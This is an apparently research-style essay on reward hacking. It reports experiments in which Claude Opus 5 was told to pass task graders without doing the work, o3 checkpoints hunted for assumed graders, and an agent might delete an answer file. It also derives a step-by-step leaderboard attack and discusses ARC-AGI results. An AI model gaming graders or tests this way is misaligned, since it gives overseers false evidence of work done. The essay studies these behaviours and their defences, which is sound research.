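Developers can also reduce the number of flaws. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used weaker models to repair the graders of three collections of tasks automatically. They then told stronger models to get full marks without doing the work. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, as percentages of trials before and after the repairs:

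| Collection | Honest success | Attack succeeds, code hidden | Attack succeeds, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 93.1 → 91.2 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 63.1 |
| KernelBench | 98.7 → 98.1 | 93.1 → 0.0 | 98.1 → 81.1 |
| SETA | 95.3 → 90.3 | 90.1 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 74.2 |

The repairs made the graders much harder to attack but slightly hurt honest work. Many flaws remained, and Opus 5 usually found one if it could read the grader's code. Hiding the code therefore still matters after the repairs. On Terminal Bench, attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time when the code was hidden and 63.1% when it was visible.

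In another test on Terminal Bench, attackers received a list of publicly known exploits. On the original graders, these hints raised Opus 5's success rate from 69.9% to 95.4%. After the first stage of repairs, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with hints and 30.1% without them, so the hints had become a distraction. Opus 5 still succeeded in 96.1% of trials at that stage when it could see the code. Changing a grader can make known exploits obsolete, but it does little to stop a system that can find the new flaw by reading the code.

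Repairing a grader can also make it reject legitimate solutions. When Zeng and colleagues left out the checks that protect these solutions, the success rate of honest attempts on Terminal Bench dropped to 71.2%. Such rejections reduce the reward for honest work, which gives a system another incentive to look for flaws.

The researchers haven't yet tested whether repaired graders reduce reward hacking during training. If developers keep repairing the graders as a model learns, the model will face a long series of evaluators with different flaws. That could leave honest work as the only behaviour that keeps earning reward. But if the model can read each new version, or gets many scored attempts at it, the same series would give it practice in finding whatever flaws remain.

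### Which kinds of variety help?

Varying the grader favours honest work when a system can't find out in time which flaw it faces. Drawing a new grader for every attempt has this effect, and so does scoring the work only once, at the end, with code the system can't read. In both cases the graders' flaws have to be independent, and honest work has to score reasonably well. None of these experiments trained two matching models on the same varied graders and showed the scores to only one, so this conclusion combines results from quite different settings.

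Varying the graders favours agents that can work out a new grader's flaw when each grader has a different flaw, stays in place for many attempts, and reveals its scores or code. Ordinary programming comes close to meeting these conditions. An agent may spend hours on one project, running its tests after every change, and the next project will have different tests with different gaps. If training rewards passing those same tests, every project gives the agent practice at finding what the tests fail to check. Rewarding the agent on separate hidden tests removes much of the benefit of exploiting those gaps, provided the hidden tests don't share them.

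Varying only the tasks under one flawed grader does neither, because the same fixed exploit keeps working.

Hiding scores is better at keeping a system from learning to probe than at restraining one that has already learned how graders work. A model may have learned this from its pretraining text, or from other training in which it could see its scores. The later o3 checkpoints searched their environments for graders that they only assumed were there. A model like that can investigate a hidden grader too, so the defence depends on how many flaws the grader has and how much the model can find out about them.

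## Does an adaptive exploiter need general intelligence?

A short program can game some hidden evaluators without representing anything about what they measure. A simple example is an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, which show each team's score on a test with secret answers.

### Random guesses against a hidden test

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied how far contestants can inflate their scores on such a leaderboard. Suppose the test has $n$ yes/no items and the score is the share of correct answers. An attacker who never looks at the questions can do the following:

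1. Submit $k$ sheets of random answers and record their scores.
2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below half.
3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the sheets now give, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. They proved that, with probability 2/3, its final score beats 50% by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. With reversed sheets, the gain is easy to calculate.

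Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if sheet $i$ has item $j$ right and −1 if it has it wrong. Adding these values over all the items gives the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. For random sheets, this total averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. Step 2 makes every total positive, and for a bell curve of that width the average positive total is $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. All items contribute equally, so after step 2

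$$\mathbb{E}[a_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

With 10,000 items this average is about 0.008, which means that each answer is right 50.4% of the time.

Step 3 adds up $k$ of these values for each item. The sum has a mean of $k\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}$. The majority is right when the sum is positive, which happens with probability

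$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The approximation works when $k$ is well below $n$, because $\Phi$ rises from 1/2 with a slope of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

With 10,000 items and 400 random sheets, the final sheet scores about 56.4% (56.3% without the last approximation). It scores 50% on fresh items, because the 400 scores contain no information about them.

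Most of the gain comes from combining the sheets. A blind selector that kept the best of the 400 would score only about 51.5%. Combining only the higher-scoring sheets, as Blum and Hardt do, gives 54.5%, and weighting each sheet by how far its score is from half gives 57.9%. The evolution strategies that Lange and colleagues tuned also average earlier candidates with weights that depend on their scores, so an outer loop that tunes such weights could find the attack without anyone programming it, though their experiments did not test this.

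Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what an attacker can learn from scores. It shows a team a new score only if the score beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Even without a margin, 400 random answer sheets set a new record only six or seven times on average, so the attacker learns very little from the others. In a simulation with 4,000 scored items, the attack strongly inflated the score on an ordinary leaderboard but caused only a small bias on the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 submissions. The rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder would have harmed honest contestants little.

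*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that an attacker can defeat the remedy by opening a new account for every submission. The organisers would also need about a million test items to guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

The attack works equally well on questions about tumours or poetry because it never uses the questions. But it needs a fixed answer key, items with two possible answers and a score that counts matches. It would fail against a test suite for sorting programs, because almost all random programs would score zero and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote over programs.

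Some attacks on less regular evaluators also transfer to new ones. Researchers have used meta-learning over many image classifiers to reduce the number of queries needed to fool an unfamiliar one. Disease-causing bacteria evade immune systems by mutation alone. Exploiting a new evaluator from a suitable family therefore doesn't require general intelligence, but it is harder to say what happens outside the family.

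### Evaluators from outside the family

The conditions the leaderboard attack needs are easy to list because people designed the attack. When training produces an inference procedure instead, its developers may not know where it stops working.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on examples from several families of mathematical functions. When training had covered a family well, the networks could recognise it from new examples and learn the particular function. They did much worse on functions outside these families.

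A patch-writer could fail in the same way while becoming more confident. The one that learned to tell suites that ignore the number of items (type A) from suites that count them (type B) might meet a new suite that breaks down at random. The doubled item would then keep its marks half the time, for reasons unrelated to counting. After ten successes and ten failures, the patch-writer would assign a 99.7% probability to type B, because each failure shifts its odds more than each success. More evidence would make the mistake worse because the true explanation isn't among those the patch-writer can consider.

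Other experiments suggest that broader training can move this boundary. Kirsch and colleagues' networks learned to classify clothing after training only on scrambled digits, and the transformers in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* handled tasks on the far side of a sphere once their training covered enough of it. But in both cases, the new tasks had the same form as the old ones. A network trained to match images with labels can use the same procedure whether the images show digits or shoes. A patch-writer trained on sorting suites has no such shared form to rely on when the new evaluator is a judge that marks essays.

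Yudelson and Ivanov's language models also did worse far from their training, but they are a less clear example. Unlike the transformers trained on functions, they could draw on knowledge from pretraining, so the limit may have come partly from how thoroughly they searched.

### Must a capable agent model its environment?

There is also a mathematical argument that adapting widely enough requires a model of the environment. If so, software that can exploit many kinds of evaluator might need to understand them in a way that a fixed procedure doesn't.

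Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, represent the environment as a network of variables, some of which cause others. An agent makes a decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on some of the variables. A *shift* changes how one or more variables behave. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that its payoff depends on
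- the best decision differs between shifts
- the agent does nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of shifts.

The agent must therefore have learned at least an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. This holds for any training method and any architecture.

Suppose one team of testers always names its files the same way and never counts items. A patch-writer can do well by sending the empty list whenever it sees that kind of name. This rule fails if someone renames the files or the team starts counting items. To do well after both changes, the patch-writer must distinguish what causes the score from what merely accompanies it. The theorem proves this for a wide range of changes.

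Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead. Their environment has fixed rules and a finite number of observable states, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. If the agent achieves a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals almost as reliably as possible, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct how likely each action is to lead to each state. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

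When a test suite is flaky, a patch-writer's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose the doubled item keeps its marks with probability 0.7. We let the patch-writer choose between two goals for its next 100 submissions of the item: keep the marks at most $r$ times, or more than $r$ times. A patch-writer that always picks the likelier goal will choose "more than" when $r$ is 69 or less and "at most" when $r$ is 70 or more. From where it switches, we can infer that the probability is about 0.7, even if we can't look inside the software.

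The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at *myopic* goals, which concern only the immediate outcome, without learning these probabilities. The doubled item matters because of what it makes possible on later attempts, so software that probes is at least not myopic in this sense.

The two theorems concern different kinds of ability, which may require different degrees of causal knowledge, according to Richens and colleagues. The probabilities that link one state to the next don't always reveal which variable caused a change. A patch-writer that pursues many goals on one suite may therefore need to know less about causes than one that must adapt to changes in the suites. Meta-selection is closer to the second case, although the first theorem's assumption about decisions may not hold, because a patch-writer can change a variable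 that affects its own score, for example by deleting the answer file.

### Why the model could still be narrow

The environment in these theorems can be very small. If test suites for sorting differ only in whether they check order, length and running time, there are eight kinds of suite. A system that handles all eight perfectly needs to model only those three yes/no facts. It could satisfy a theorem about adapting to every shift in that environment without knowing anything about why people sort lists.

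*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Even in a larger environment, a patch-writer's model can leave out the suite's author, the programming language and the company that will use the program if none of these affects the best patch. The paper also notes that some people regard a policy as containing a model implicitly.

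A program can also contain a model without planning with it. In the leaderboard attack, the running total of votes for each item is a noisy estimate of the answer key. With 400 random sheets, these totals give the right answer 56% of the time. We could call the 10,000 totals a model of the evaluator, but the program only reports the majority and never considers alternatives. The theorems show what someone could work out from an agent's behaviour, not whether the agent has the explicit model for planning described earlier.

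Richens and Everitt go further, calling causal models a necessary ingredient of robust and general AI. They note that such a model can be used to optimise any objective over the environment's variables. But a necessary ingredient may not be sufficient, and "any objective" is limited to the variables in the model. A patch-writer with a causal model of sorting suites might be able to write good patches or empty ones, depending on its objective, but it still couldn't mark an essay.

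The argument from world models is more convincing when the evaluators are more varied. Test suites, essay judges and human reviewers look very different, but people design or train all of them, so their flaws often have the same causes. Designers forget unusual cases, measure whatever is easy to measure and assume that nobody will try to cheat. A system that used these regularities to find flaws in all three would need a broad model of human purposes and habits, and enough knowledge of programming and writing to act on it.

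### How much breadth counts as general?

Two well-known definitions of intelligence treat breadth differently. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for an agent with policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is bounded, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

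If we treat every evaluator as an environment, software that exploits only sorting suites scores well in a small part of this sum. Its total rises with each new kind of evaluator it can handle. The formula sets no threshold between narrow and general ability, and it gives a high score the same credit whether the agent worked out what to do or its programmers built in the answer. Successful exploits count fully because the reward is whatever the environment gives.

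In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase it through built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had and the difficulty of the generalisation. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes generalising to novel tasks from skill at tasks that developers can prepare for.

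The leaderboard attack earns some credit under Legg and Hutter's definition because it handles an unlimited number of answer keys. It earns almost none under Chollet's, because its programmers supplied the whole method and it acquires no other. A network that discovers the attack after practising on a million leaderboards also rates low under Chollet's definition, since the outer loop needed so much experience. It would rate much higher if it then worked out how to game an essay judge within ten attempts.

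Whether an adaptive exploiter needs general intelligence depends on which evaluators it has to exploit and how much it has practiced on similar ones. A few learned tests may be enough for sorting suites. Software that could exploit any evaluator people might build, within a few attempts and without earlier practice on that type, would come close to general intelligence under either definition. Coding agents are in between, because their evaluators are mostly test suites but the software under test can be almost anything.

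### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system adapts to interactive tasks it has never seen. Each task is an abstract, turn-based game that people can solve, with several levels and no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an agent has to explore the game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan how to reach that goal.

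The score depends on how many actions the agent takes, including those it uses to explore as well as those that carry out a strategy, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for a level as the ratio of human actions to agent actions, squared and then capped. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players.

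An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25% on that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. As in the K-loophole model, a probe has to save more actions than it uses. A very low score can mean that an agent failed or that it searched wastefully.

The Decoder reported that when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models from that spring, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that both models mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted its actions on the wrong rules. A system that depends on a repertoire of exploits would make a similar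 mistake with an evaluator that only looked familiar.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Astra's best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations.

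Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December, gives newer scores for both harnesses:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, at 81.2%. Each model's weights are the same in both columns, so the gaps in the table show how much adaptation depends on memory. A model that forgets why it ruled out an idea may have to test it again, which uses up actions. A patch-writer that remembered its scores but not the conclusions it drew from them might also have to repeat tests.

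ARC Prize also found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote their mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning its moves. An explicit model of this kind separates the fourth grade of behaviour from simpler probing, although here it describes a game instead of a flawed evaluator.

### Have the models become general or well practised?

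High scores on unfamiliar games are strong evidence that language models can now infer rules and goals at run time. But the games share a format that developers have been able to study since March, so developers could have trained models on many similar games without seeing the hidden ones.

Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, may be an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the score to better logical reasoning. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, yet it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre, although his test can't show what data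 Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the gain came from a narrow, learned skill at inferring the rules of a large family of games.

In an earlier, more extreme case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness with a hand-designed strategy. The model scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. Its general abilities couldn't make up for a strategy that didn't fit the second game.

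ARC Prize's results from autumn 2026 also suggest that solving a puzzle from given examples and seeking out evidence are partly separate abilities. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks show a few inputs with their outputs and ask for the pattern, so a model has nothing to explore:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
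| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inkling 2 Small does nearly as well as GPT-6.2 on the first benchmark but scores only 2.55% on the third. The squared penalty exaggerates the gap, and the results don't list the harness each model used. Still, a model can evidently be very good at inferring a rule from examples but poor at discovering an unknown rule efficiently. An exploiter needs to be able to discover rules efficiently unless it can read the evaluator's code.

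ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test the claim about flaws, because an agent that finishes a level has done what the designers wanted, so the proxy score and the intended reward agree. Researchers could adapt the benchmark by adding a flaw to some games, such as a counter that raises the score without any progress towards the goal. The flaw would have to differ from game to game, so that no fixed exploit worked on all of them. If they then put the same flaws in test suites and essay judges, they could measure how well an agent's ability to find them carried over from games.

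Even a benchmark meant to measure general ability may not require it. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's results, Reflection's language model Beam 1.0 scored 23.5% on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but the small model did well without a language model's broad knowledge, on puzzles designed to be hard to prepare for.
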